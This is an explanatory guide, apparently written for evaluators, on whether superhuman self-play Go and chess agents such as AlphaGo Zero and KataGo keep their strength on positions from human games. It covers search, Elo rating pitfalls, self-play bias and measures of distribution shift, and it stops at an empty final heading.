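# Testing whether a superhuman game-playing agent stays strong on human input

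## What is being tested: self-play agents and human input

A self-play agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. The best-known ones play chess and Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who occupies or surrounds more of the board wins. In 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that began with random moves and learned without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 out of 100 games against an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in 2016.

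Researchers usually call such agents superhuman, meaning that they can beat the best humans under stated conditions. But most of the games that support this claim are between programs. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, was compared with human players indirectly, by beating AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten a human champion. An evaluator therefore has to check whether an agent's strength carries over to positions from human games or to games against people.

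### Position, policy, value estimate and search

A position is the state of the game at one moment. In Go that includes some history, since the rules forbid certain repetitions, and AlphaGo Zero's input therefore holds the last eight board states as well as whose turn it is. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, use a single neural network f that turns a position s into two outputs:

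(p, v) = f(s)

The first output, p, is the policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, here the 361 points plus the option to pass. The second, v, is the value, the network's prediction of the result for the player to move. It ranges from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so a value of 0.2 corresponds to a win probability of 60%.

The agent does not simply play the policy's favourite move. It first looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move a with the highest total of

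Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value estimate of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through it, and k is a constant. "Total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves available at that position. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. In a match, the agent then plays the move with the most visits.

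The policy strongly affects which moves the search simulates. Suppose only two moves are legal, the policy gives A 0.99 and B 0.01, and A keeps returning an average value of 0.2. Suppose also that k is 1.1, as Wu (2019) chose for KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, and that an untried move starts at Q = 0, as in AlphaGo Zero. B then gets its first simulation only after A has had about 510. If B is the winning move, a search of 400 simulations will miss it, but a search of 1,600 might find it.

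"The agent" has to mean a network together with a search budget, because playing strength depends heavily on search. In a tournament at five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 (a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four). The same network without search reached 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

### Once round the training loop

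Training starts from a network with random weights. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, using 1,600 simulations, or about 0.4 seconds, to choose each move. For the first 30 moves of a game, the agent picks moves in proportion to how often the search visited them, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most-visited move. It also mixes random noise into the policy at the root of each search (25% noise, 75% policy) so that the search occasionally explores moves like B above. A game ends when both sides pass, when one side's prospects fall below a resignation threshold, or when the game reaches a maximum length.

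Every position in the finished game then becomes a training example with three parts: the position s, the search probabilities π (how the search divided its visits among the moves), and the winner z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. If the network estimated 0.2, the term is 1.44 if the player lost and 0.64 if the player won. The second term pulls the policy towards the search probabilities. If the search gave a move 80% and the policy gave it only 10%, that move adds 1.84 to the loss. It adds 0.18 once the policy also gives it 80%. The last term penalizes large weights.

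The self-play loop works because the network plays better with search than without it. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a feedback loop in which the network learns to predict the stronger moves it finds by reading ahead, and the improved network then makes the next round of reading stronger. After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's newest network played 400 games against the current best network and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaGo Zero's first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games, and a second, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games.

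No person takes part in this loop. The agent's own games supply the positions, the opponent and the promotion test. The value estimate predicts how a game between two copies of a strong agent would end, because z records who won when two such copies played on from the position.

### The main agents

AlphaGo Zero and its immediate successors are no longer current, but they are still worth knowing because their developers published detailed comparisons. DeepMind's AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Wu reports that AlphaZero's main Go run used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for several days. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks. Facebook (2019) put the total at 20 million self-play games.

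Leela Chess Zero is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero for chess and is still a leading engine. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design raised its rating by more than 100 Elo points and led to tournament victories over Stockfish, generally regarded as the strongest engine.

KataGo is the agent that matters most for Go. Wu built it in 2019 by improving the AlphaZero method in several ways. It surpassed ELF OpenGo's final model after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation. Volunteers have supplied the computing power since November 2020, and the project's training site lists more than 106 million training games. For most of that time the networks were convolutional, meaning that each layer combined information from neighbouring points, with some added components that used information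 from the whole board. In 2026 the project moved to transformers, whose layers let every point draw directly on every other point. A release on 29 July added support for transformers, the first ones entered the training run on 25 August, and a transformer is now the strongest confidently rated network. The developers suspect that training problems are still limiting the new networks. Most published tests of KataGo used the earlier convolutional networks, so each result should be reported with the name of the network tested.

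KataGo is no longer trained purely on self-play. Its developers began adding some outside data at the end of their June 2020 run. According to the project's README, the benefit is mild against some opponents and noticeable when the program analyses kinds of situations that occur in human games but not in self-play.

That remark is one reason to doubt that a rating transfers automatically. Another is that self-play can inflate the rating itself. Silver and colleagues added the results of two human matches to their Elo calculation because self-play bias would otherwise have made the numbers unrealistically high, and according to KataGo's site, its ratings may be mildly inflated because its networks play only one another. KataGo's *Extra Networks* also warns that a small network by an outside contributor, apparently optimised to win head-to-head games against superhuman opponents, might be fragile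 and play poor moves when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations. The warning is a developer's impression, without measurements, but it describes the failure that a rating from games between programs would hide.

### Positions, opponents and partners

"Human input" covers several different situations. One is a recorded position from a human game, where people made all the earlier moves on both sides. They may have left a tangle of weak groups that two copies of the agent would have settled fifty moves earlier. An evaluator can score the agent's move or its value estimate in that position, or let it play on against another program. No person is responding to the agent's moves, so the test isolates its judgement of the position.

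In a game against a live human opponent, the agent chooses half of the moves. This can make the test easier, because the agent may steer towards positions it handles well or win before its weak spots come up. The test is also harder in one respect, because a person can probe for mistakes and return to them in the next game. An agent could do well against professionals and still misjudge positions from their games with each other, or judge those positions well and still do badly against professionals.

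An agent's aim changes when it has a human partner. In Go and chess, one side's gain is the other side's loss, and a winning move stays winning whatever the opponent replies. In a cooperative game, a move that sets up a clever continuation is useless if the partner doesn't see it. Self-play gives the agent a partner who shares all of its habits, so it can learn private conventions that work very well with a copy of itself but badly with people, even if it understands the game correctly. Chess is of little use for studying this problem, although Monroe and colleagues mention work by Hamade and colleagues (2024) that used models of human play to study cooperation between people and AI.

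### Playing well, predicting moves, predicting winners

An agent that chooses good moves need not be good at predicting what people will play or who will win a human game. AlphaGo Zero's results show that these abilities are separate. Silver and colleagues compared its self-play network with a second network of the same architecture, trained on human games from the online server KGS. They tested both kinds of network on a collection of professional games.

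| Network | Matches the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error is the average squared gap between value estimate and result, divided by four, so that a forecaster who called every position even would score 0.25. The human-trained network was the best of the three at guessing professionals' moves and the worst at guessing the winner. As a player it was far weaker, and the self-taught agent was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. (One sentence in the paper's main text credits the human-trained network with the better predictions of game outcomes. The paper's own table of errors contradicts it, and the next sentence discusses move prediction, so it looks like a slip.)

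The gap in predicting winners should be read with some caution, because some of the 0.207 probably reflects the training setup. The KGS games were played by amateurs, and Silver and colleagues gave the value term only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on them, to prevent overfitting. The split between strength and move prediction is better supported, because Facebook saw it too. ELF OpenGo's ability to predict professionals' moves levelled off in the first tenth of training, while its playing strength kept rising.

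A percentage of matched moves is therefore not a grade for playing strength. When the agent and the professional disagree, either may be right.

Researchers now train separate networks to predict human moves. In chess, Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 from the same design that strengthened Leela Chess Zero, but trained it on fast games between people on the website Lichess. It takes both players' ratings as input because a beginner and a master will often play different moves in the same position. In testing, it predicted the move the person played 57.1% of the time, against 55.9% for the previous best model. The test left out each game's first ten moves, which are easy to memorise, and positions where a player was short of time.

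*Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human chess moves and treats KataGo's human-trained network, released in 2024, as its counterpart in Go. That network runs alongside KataGo's usual one and can imitate players from beginner to top amateur level. In the release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, KataGo's developers compare its output to a player's "first instinct with no reading" and expect it to be less accurate for high-ranked players, who do read ahead.

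Forecasting the winner of a human game is a separate difficulty, because z recorded the results of self-play games. Suppose White has a winning attack that requires six exact moves. If two copies of the agent played from this position, White would win nearly every time, so a value estimate of 0.9 for White would be correct for perfect or near-perfect play. But two club players might split their games evenly from the same position, and the estimate would be a poor forecast of their results. Handicap games, in which the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones, show the same problem in practice. Black's estimated win rate often stays close to 100% through one major mistake after another and moves only when the game has become very close. KataGo therefore also reports an expected score, which falls with each mistake.

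## Work out what the agent's rating measured

An Elo rating is a number that converts into a forecast of results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Two players with equal ratings should each win half their games. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. A draw counts as half a win, so in chess a 200-point lead could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

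The formula is a rescaled version of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength S and sets

P(A beats B) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

A player who wins 75% of games against B has three times B's strength. Wise (2021), in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*, uses a ladder of players to explain why ratings are logarithms of strength. If each player beats the one below 75% of the time, the strengths are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, which soon become unwieldy. The Elo rating of a player with strength S is R = 400 · log₁₀(S), so these four players are rated 0, 191, 382 and 573. The model predicts that the top player will beat the bottom one 27 times for every loss, even if the two have never played each other.

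Silver and colleagues published enough results to check the formula on AlphaGo Zero. In the five-second tournament that gave AlphaGo Zero its rating of 5,185, AlphaGo Master reached 4,858. (AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method but began its training with human games, and in January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.) Under the formula, the 327-point difference gives AlphaGo Zero an 87% chance of winning each game. The two programs then played 100 games with two hours of thinking time each, and AlphaGo Zero won 89.

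The preprint's formula uses e where the formula above uses 10, which looks like a slip. With e, a 200-point lead would mean 62%, but the preprint equates 200 points with 75%. The forecast for the match would have been 69% with e. Wise's derivation has an extra factor of ln(10), about 2.3, which restores the usual numbers.

The agreement between 87% and 89% is reassuring, but 100 games are not many. The 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 81% to 94%, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 255 to 470 points. The forecast held under a different time control, but the two programs had already met in the tournament, so the match leaves open how AlphaGo Zero would do against an unfamiliar opponent.

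### Fitting ratings to results

Developers rate a group of players by finding the ratings that make the observed results most probable. Under those ratings, each player's actual number of wins equals the number the formula predicts against the opponents that player faced. If A won 75 of 100 games against B and neither played anyone else, A's rating is 191 points above B's. Silver and colleagues used a program called BayesElo, which adds a prior assumption about how far apart players' ratings are likely to be. Without a prior, a player who won every game would have an infinite rating.

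After a tournament, chess federations traditionally update a player's rating by adding a constant times the difference between actual and expected wins. This shortcut works for a dozen games but fails badly for the hundreds that programs play. In Wise's example, a player who starts at 1,250 wins 65% of games against an opponent also rated 1,250. The correct rating is about 1,358, but the shortcut, applied to 400 games at once with a constant of 116, gives 8,210. An evaluator should therefore check that a developer calculated the rating by fitting all the games together.

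A fitted rating also has sampling error. If two players play n games and one wins each with probability p, the standard error of the rating difference is about 174 / √(n · p · (1 − p)) points. For 400 games between equal players, the standard error is 17 points, so the 95% range is 34 points either way. Wise remarks that a 20-point lead would take hundreds of games to detect reliably, and by this formula it takes nearly 1,200.

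Lopsided matches are even less informative about the size of a rating gap. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, for example, was compatible with any lead above about 600 points. Large rating differences therefore come from adding up smaller ones. In KataGo's ratings, a lead of 1,150 points means that the stronger network wins about three games in four against networks that win three in four against others, and so on for six steps. KataGo's developer, lightvector, warns in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* against reading such a lead as a measured record of 750 wins per loss, since nobody plays enough games between the strongest and weakest of these networks to check that ratio.

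### When the schedule decides the rating

Adding up the steps is valid only if one number per player is enough to predict the results of every pairing. The formula has no term for an opponent's style, the starting position or the clock, so using it also means assuming that future games will resemble the rated ones in these respects.

Intransitivity breaks the first assumption most visibly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If A plays B and B plays C, but A never plays C, the best-fitting ratings put A 191 points above B and B 191 points above C. A is then 382 points above C, and the formula gives A a 90% chance of beating C, when A would actually win 25% of those games. More games between the same pairs would narrow the forecast's margin of error without correcting the forecast.

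Any of the three players can come out on top, depending on which pair never meets:

| Pairs that play | A | B | C | Forecast for the missing pair | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 382 | 191 | 0 | A beats C, 90% | 25% |
| B–C and C–A | 0 | 382 | 191 | B beats A, 90% | 25% |
| C–A and A–B | 191 | 0 | 382 | C beats B, 90% | 25% |

If all three pairs play equally often, all three ratings are equal, and the formula predicts 50% for every game although no pairing is even. A few games between A and C do little to correct the ratings. With 1,000 games each for A–B and B–C but only 10 for A–C, A is still rated about 370 points above C.

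Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a group of players by two tables, one with the true probability P(i, j) that player i beats player j, and one with the frequency Q(i, j) with which the two meet. They then look for ratings at which no player would gain or lose points on average. Writing E(i, j) for the Elo forecast, the condition for every player i is

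Σⱼ Q(i, j) · (P(i, j) − E(i, j)) = 0

If the schedule connects all the players, directly or through others, exactly one set of rating differences satisfies this condition, so the fit produces an answer even for a cycle like the one above. But the answer is the same for every schedule only if the win probabilities are additive, meaning that for any three players A, B and C, the rating gap implied by A's games against C equals the gap implied by A's games against B plus the gap implied by B's games against C.

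The proof works much like the example. If the schedule links the players without any loops, only one path of games connects any two of them, and their rating difference is the sum of the gaps along that path. When the probabilities are not additive, some pair of players has two possible paths with different sums, so their rating difference depends on which path the schedule includes.

Additivity is a stronger requirement than the absence of cycles. If A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 80%, there is no cycle, but additivity would require A to beat C 90% of the time. A's rating lead over C is 382 points if A and C never meet, but about 298 if all pairs meet equally often. So an agent's rating can still depend on the schedule even if an evaluator finds no cycles among its opponents.

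The theorem proves that the effect exists but doesn't give its size in Go or chess. Hamilton and colleagues propose a way to measure it. Their measure splits the table of implied rating gaps into an additive part and a cyclic part and compares their sizes. A value above 1 means that the cyclic part is larger. The three-player cycle scores about 3.7, and an additive ladder of three players with 75% steps scores about 0.2. The measure needs a win rate for every pair of players. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors, a close estimate took more than 1,000 games per pair, although a rough indication took far fewer. One hundred networks make 4,950 pairs, so a close estimate would take about five million games.

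Cycles may be less common among the strongest players. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) compared many real games to a spinning top, with many cycles at middling levels of skill and few near the top. That pattern describes the players they sampled, so it doesn't rule out a single opponent who beats the champion and loses to everyone else.

### Giving each player more than one number

If one number per player cannot describe a cycle, an obvious remedy is to add more. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, discuss several such systems. Multidimensional Elo, or m-Elo, keeps the ordinary rating R and gives each player additional pairs of numbers (u, v). With one pair, the effective lead of A over B becomes

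(R_A − R_B) + (u_A · v_B − v_A · u_B)

and this goes into the Elo formula in place of the plain difference. The extra term can represent the cycle exactly. Give A, B and C the same R, and let (u, v) be (14.8, 0) for A, (−7.4, 12.9) for B and (−7.4, −12.9) for C. The lead of A over B is then 14.8 × 12.9, or 191 points. B has the same lead over C, and C has the same lead over A, so every forecast is the correct 75%. A related system, the disc rating, gives each player two scores, called skill and consistency.

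These systems still need results from all three pairs. If A and C have never played, the ladder of 382, 191 and 0 with every u and v at zero fits the results perfectly. The circle fits them just as well, but the two give opposite predictions for A against C. The extra numbers can describe only weaknesses that opponents in the pool have already exposed.

Even with complete results, m-Elo does not always recover the right order. Vadori and Savani prove that the part of m-Elo meant to capture overall skill can rank players wrongly even when the game has no cycles. Ordinary Elo has the same defect. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. In a round robin, B wins more games than A because it beats C so often, and its rating ends up about 120 points higher. A developer who used these ratings to predict the winner of a match between A and B would pick B, which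 is slightly more likely to lose.

Vadori and Savani's remedy is to compress the win margins before fitting, so that a 99% win rate counts for little more than a 51% one, and to reverse the compression afterwards. They prove that with enough compression, this method ranks the players correctly whenever a correct order exists and no pair is exactly even. The guarantee covers only the players in the table, so if an agent has played only programs, it doesn't cover how the agent ranks against people.

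### Anchors and self-play bias

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating doesn't change its forecasts. Developers fix the scale by assigning ratings to one or more players, called anchors. KataGo's scale gives random play a rating of 0, and one KataGo network was rated about 13,227 when lightvector wrote. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 comes from a scale with different anchors and different players, so the gap of about 8,000 points doesn't measure the difference in strength between the two programs.

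The best possible anchor is a perfect player. Nobody has one for chess or full-size Go, but Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, had one for Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones set its rating to zero. Every pair of his agents played 1,024 games, half with each colour, and the best agents also played MoHex. A rating of −50 on this scale means a 43% score against perfect play.

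Silver and colleagues had to anchor their ratings to values from their previous paper, which they kept fixed for AlphaGo Fan and three older programs: Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo. To counter self-play bias, they also added two matches against humans: AlphaGo Fan against Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee against Lee Sedol.

They do not explain how the bias arises, but a likely mechanism is that each network learns some tricks that work only against closely related networks. Suppose each of ten successive networks beats its predecessor 64% of the time, which is worth 100 points a step and 1,000 points in all. If a third of each gain comes from such tricks, the last network is only about 667 points better than the starting one against outsiders. An outsider 900 points above the starting network would have a 36% chance against the last network according to the ratings, but would actually win 79% of the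 time.

Only part of AlphaGo Zero's rating scale is based on games against people. AlphaGo Lee's five games against Lee Sedol are compatible with a win rate between 28% and over 99%, so AlphaGo Lee might have been anywhere from 160 rating points weaker than Lee Sedol to 900 points stronger. AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, based entirely on games between programs.

Silver and colleagues do not list AlphaGo Master's 60 wins against professionals among the human results used in the rating calculation. Those wins are still the better evidence that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman. Winning 60 games without a loss implies a lead of at least 500 rating points over those opponents, and AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master directly. The argument assumes that an agent that beats AlphaGo Master will also beat the people AlphaGo Master beat, which is quite plausible for two programs so closely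 related. AlphaGo Zero's exact rating of 5,185 has much weaker support as a measure of strength against humans.

Long chains make the bias worse. A forum post, *best way to determine elos of a group*, considers 400 networks, each rated only by games against the one before. If every link has a random error of 10 points, the errors partly cancel, and the last network's error relative to the first is about 200 points (10 × √400). The post suggests making every twentieth network an anchor and playing four times as many games between anchors, which reduces the error to little more than 20 points. But this reduces only random error. If self-play inflated every link by 2 points, the inflation would add up to 800 points by the last network, and more games between related networks would not reveal it.

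KataGo's developers rate networks using games separate from those that supply training data. Their public training run had played about 2.14 million of these rating games by mid-September 2026. The developers vary each network's opponents to limit the effect of intransitivity, and they publish 95% error bars. Varying the opponents should prevent a network from earning a high rating by exploiting one predecessor, but a weakness shared by all the networks would still not show up in the ratings. The developers caution about mild inflation in the ratings but don't estimate its size.

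### Questions to put to a published rating

The most useful data to request from a developer are the head-to-head results behind the ratings. An evaluator can then remove one opponent, refit the ratings of the others and compare the forecasts with the results against the omitted opponent. Removing a whole family of related programs or adding games against unrelated opponents makes the test harder and more relevant. As of 2024, KataGo's developers reported that it won more than 80% or 90% of games against older benchmark programs while using less computation. Those results support the claim that KataGo is strong against programs outside its own family, but its rating against people may be different.

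The evaluator needs to know which players' ratings the developer fixed as anchors, and how many links in the chain of opponents separate the agent from the nearest human. The calculation of AlphaGo Zero's rating included no games between AlphaGo Zero and humans.

A rating also depends on the time allowed per move. Silver and colleagues used 0.4 seconds per move for the ratings in their training curves, five seconds per move for the final tournament and two hours per player for the matches, so a rating quoted without its time control is ambiguous. KataGo's rating games give both networks the same number of visits (search simulations) instead of the same amount of time. A large network takes longer over each visit, so it can have the highest rating and still lose to a smaller one when both have equal time. When the project was testing networks with 60 blocks of layers, lightvector judged them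 not yet strong enough to replace the 40-block ones, given the extra computation they required.

Error bars can mislead because they usually describe a player's position relative to its neighbours. On KataGo's scale, lightvector advises reading them against networks within about 300 points. If new games between old, weak networks shrink the estimated gap between them from 2,050 points to 2,000, the rating of every later network drops by 50, even though none of those networks has become weaker.

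A second problem is that the player at the top of a long list has often been lucky. One KataGo user noticed that the leading network's rating was above 13,250 after about 2,000 games and fell to 13,227 after some 1,300 more. To guard against this, KataGo's developers choose their "strongest confidently rated" network by subtracting two standard deviations from each rating before comparing them.

Starting positions are the easiest item to overlook, because a normal rated game of Go begins with an empty board and the two programs choose every move. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against some opponent, except from a certain kind of position, where it wins only 50%. If 1% of the rated games pass through such positions, the agent's overall score is 89.6%, and the weakness lowers its rating by 8 points, far less than a typical error bar. If an evaluator then starts the games from human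 positions, 40% of them the difficult kind, the agent's score falls to 74% and its rating lead drops from 374 points to 182, even though neither program has changed.

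## Check how far human games lie from the training games

Positions that are rare in self-play barely affect an agent's training, just as those that are rare in rated games barely affect its rating. An evaluator can estimate how far human games lie from self-play before scoring any moves.

### Why rare positions count for little

Let d_self(s) be the share of position s among all self-play positions, and d_human(s) its share in human games. Let e(s) be the agent's error in s, for example the chance that it plays a losing move when it had a winning one. Its average error in self-play is

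E_self = Σ d_self(s) · e(s)

Training minimises an average of this kind, with the loss in place of e(s). The average error on human games uses the same errors with different weights:

E_human = Σ d_self(s) · w(s) · e(s), where w(s) = d_human(s) / d_self(s)

The weight w(s) is how many times more often people reach the position than the agent does.

Take an invented agent that errs in 1% of ordinary positions and in 20% of one difficult family, perhaps positions with several large, weak groups. The family makes up 0.1% of self-play and 10% of human games. Then

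E_self = 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 20% ≈ 1.0%

E_human = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

The family has a weight of 100. Halving the agent's error on it would lower the average self-play error by 0.01 percentage points, and so would reducing the error on ordinary positions from 1% to 0.99%. On human games, halving the error on the family would lower the average error by one percentage point, while the improvement on ordinary positions would lower it by less than 0.01 points. The problem is also easy to miss in a spot check, because a random sample of 1,000 self-play positions has a 37% chance of containing no member of the family.

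Where people reach a position that self-play never reaches, d_self(s) is zero and the weight is undefined. The agent's self-play error would be the same whether it erred there every time or never. In Go, people reach such positions almost immediately if the evaluator counts exact positions. In the 2021 forum exchange *Opening study with KataGo*, lightvector described the training data as a stream of positions that never repeats after the very early opening. The evaluator therefore has to compare families of positions, and the weights depend on how broadly it defines them. For example, "games with a weak group" might have a weight of 3 but include a narrower type with a weight of 1,000.

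The relevant self-play games are the ones the final network learned from. These may not include the clumsy positions from early in training, when the agent played like a beginner. Wu trained KataGo on a moving window of recent data. By the end of the 2019 run, the window held about 22 million of the 241 million positions recorded, and the beginner games had long since dropped out.

An agent may still judge a rare position well, because its network can generalise from similar positions. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Tic-Tac-Toe, which is small enough to compare the agent's value estimate with the true result in every legal position. The AlphaZero agents learned to play optimally, but many of their value estimates were wrong, and the errors were largest in positions they had rarely or never visited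 in training. In some positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss.

The same thing can happen to networks trained on human games. lightvector's 2018 notes, *GoNN*, describe networks that sometimes tried to rescue stones from a working ladder, a chase across the board that ends in capture, even when one of their inputs marked the ladder as working. The likely reason, according to lightvector, is that professionals don't get into such situations, so their games contain few examples. lightvector expected self-play to fix this mistake, but ordinary self-play has gaps too. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that modern Go programs all failed on the famous problem 120 in a collection from the 1700s, although self-play had made them extremely good at ordinary games.

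### Optimal from the start or from every position

There is an argument that none of this matters for a strong enough agent, because optimal play can't be exploited. In a two-player zero-sum game like Go or chess, write u(σ, τ) for the agent's result when it follows strategy σ and its opponent follows τ. A perfect strategy σ* satisfies

u(σ*, τ) ≥ V for every τ

where V is the result when both sides play perfectly. However strangely a human opponent plays, a perfect agent that starts from the first move will do at least as well as V.

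The guarantee covers only positions that can arise while the agent follows σ*. Suppose the first player can open with A or B, and σ* always opens with A. Its moves after B could be terrible without ever making it lose a game. If an evaluator gives the agent a position from a human game that opened with B, the guarantee does not apply. To be guaranteed to play well from any position the evaluator might choose, the agent would need an optimal move in every legal position.

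Researchers use two standards of optimal play. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) defines solving a game as finding a strategy that guarantees the best possible outcome whatever the opponent plays. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) defines perfect play as choosing an optimal move in every legal position.

Kong and colleagues found that an agent can play its own games without a mistake and still make mistakes in other positions. They trained an agent on Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a grid, together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. They also gave it extra training on an exact solver's moves. On a 10-by-11 board, the agent made no mistakes in 60 games against itself, but it chose wrongly in 6 of 35 positions that the researchers had reached by random moves. On a 9-by-10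 board, it made a few mistakes in its own games and none in 34 random positions, so positions from outside an agent's games are not always harder for it.

In Connect Four, an ordinary AlphaZero agent matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in its own games but on only 33 of 56 random positions, or 59%. The sample is small (95% interval about 46% to 71%), and the solver ranks faster wins higher, so some mismatches may be moves that win more slowly. Random positions also differ from positions in human games.

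No trained agent for full-size Go is perfect. Husna and Müller had KataGo play winnable endgames against an exact solver. With 500 visits per move, an 18-block network won 90.8% of the games from one set of endgames and all the games from an easier set.

Some mistakes may be hard for an opponent to provoke. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) reports Go positions in which strong agents running few simulations made mistakes that amateurs could recognise, but its method could not steer the agents into those positions. A recorded human game could still contain such a position.

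The guarantee is also useless when V is a loss. In a handicap game, White starts in a position that is almost certainly lost against perfect play. Every move is then equally optimal, including moves that give a human opponent no chance to make a mistake.

### Measuring the distance

An evaluator should apply each of the following measures to the human games and, as a baseline, to games by the agent that were not used in training.

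A natural first check is how much probability the agent's policy p gives to the moves that people played. Over n moves, the average surprise is

D = −(1/n) Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

and e^D, the perplexity, converts it into an equivalent number of equally likely moves. One of lightvector's human-trained networks scored 1.378 on games by strong amateurs, equivalent to choosing among about four moves. If a self-play agent scored 1.4 on its own games and 2.3 on human games, the equivalent number would rise from four to ten.

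This measures how unusual the moves are, not how unusual the positions are. A strange but harmless move may lead to an ordinary position, while fifty plausible moves may lead to a complicated one that self-play never produces. The average is also sensitive to blunders, because a single move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 9.2 to the sum, as much as six or seven ordinary moves.

Recent moves also complicate the measurement, because the policy takes them as input along with the stones. In training, these moves are nearly always good. lightvector suspected that this could make a policy "too obedient", so that it answers an opponent's bad move locally when the urgent point is elsewhere. A position can therefore be unfamiliar because of how it arose, even if the arrangement of stones is common. If the network has learned to work without the move history, an evaluator can remove the history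 and see whether the preferred move changes.

If a Go program has a public archive of self-play games, the evaluator can look up each position in a human game and note the first move that leads to a position not in the archive. The lookup should treat rotated and mirrored boards as the same position. Almost every game will leave the archive early, including new games by the agent itself, and a larger archive makes this happen later even though the agent hasn't changed. The method also doesn't distinguish a game that leaves through an irrelevant exchange in a corner from one that leaves through a disastrous mistake.

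Lopsidedness is easier to interpret. An amateur of about 2 dan, posting in the thread with Fairbairn and Spight, reported losing about 27 points through mistakes in the first 50 moves of one game, by KataGo's count. KataGo's training data contain relatively few positions in which one side is hopelessly behind. Once the losing side's win probability p has been below 5% for five turns in a row, Wu's program keeps only a fraction of the positions it would otherwise record:

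0.1 + 0.9 · p / 0.05

At a win probability of 1%, it keeps 28% of them. The evaluator should measure lopsidedness in points, because win probability hardly changes once a game is nearly decided.

But the two players' mistakes can cancel out, leaving an even position that is still very strange. A lopsided position may be quite simple, with one large group captured and little left to fight over. And because the agent under test estimates who is ahead, a position it misjudges may look balanced.

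The last measure compares the network's immediate judgement with the result of a long search. For the policy p and the search probabilities π, a standard measure of disagreement is

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / p(a))

The KL divergence of the search's visit shares from the policy's move probabilities is zero when the two agree. If the policy gives two moves probabilities of 10% and 90%, but the search gives them 80% and 20% of its visits, the divergence is 1.36 nats. Grupen and colleagues use the same formula to compare an agent's move probabilities with those implied by its value estimates one move ahead, which exposes contradictions between the policy and value outputs.

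Large disagreements between the network's output before search and the search result show where that output is unreliable, though they also occur in familiar positions with sharp tactics. Agreement is only limited evidence of accuracy, because the search relies on the same network and can repeat its error. Rotating the board is an easy extra check, since the correct evaluation stays the same. In the forum thread's examples, which used familiar openings and a long search, KataGo's win probabilities for equivalent moves differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Much larger differences on human positions would suggest that the evaluations there are unreliable. Small differences wouldn't rule out an error, because a network can make the same mistake in every orientation.

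lightvector objected in that thread to talk of "the" margin of error of a win probability, and asked what the error is supposed to be relative to. Imagine two equally strong agents that both give Black 90% in some position. One varies its moves and wins about 90 of 100 games when it plays the position out against itself. The other always plays the same moves, so Black wins either all 100 games or none. By this test, the second agent's estimate is off by 10 or 90 points, although a user might have just as much reason to trust it. lightvector's advice is to report exactly what disagrees with what, in which kind of position, and by how much.

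### The same distance can matter more for some networks

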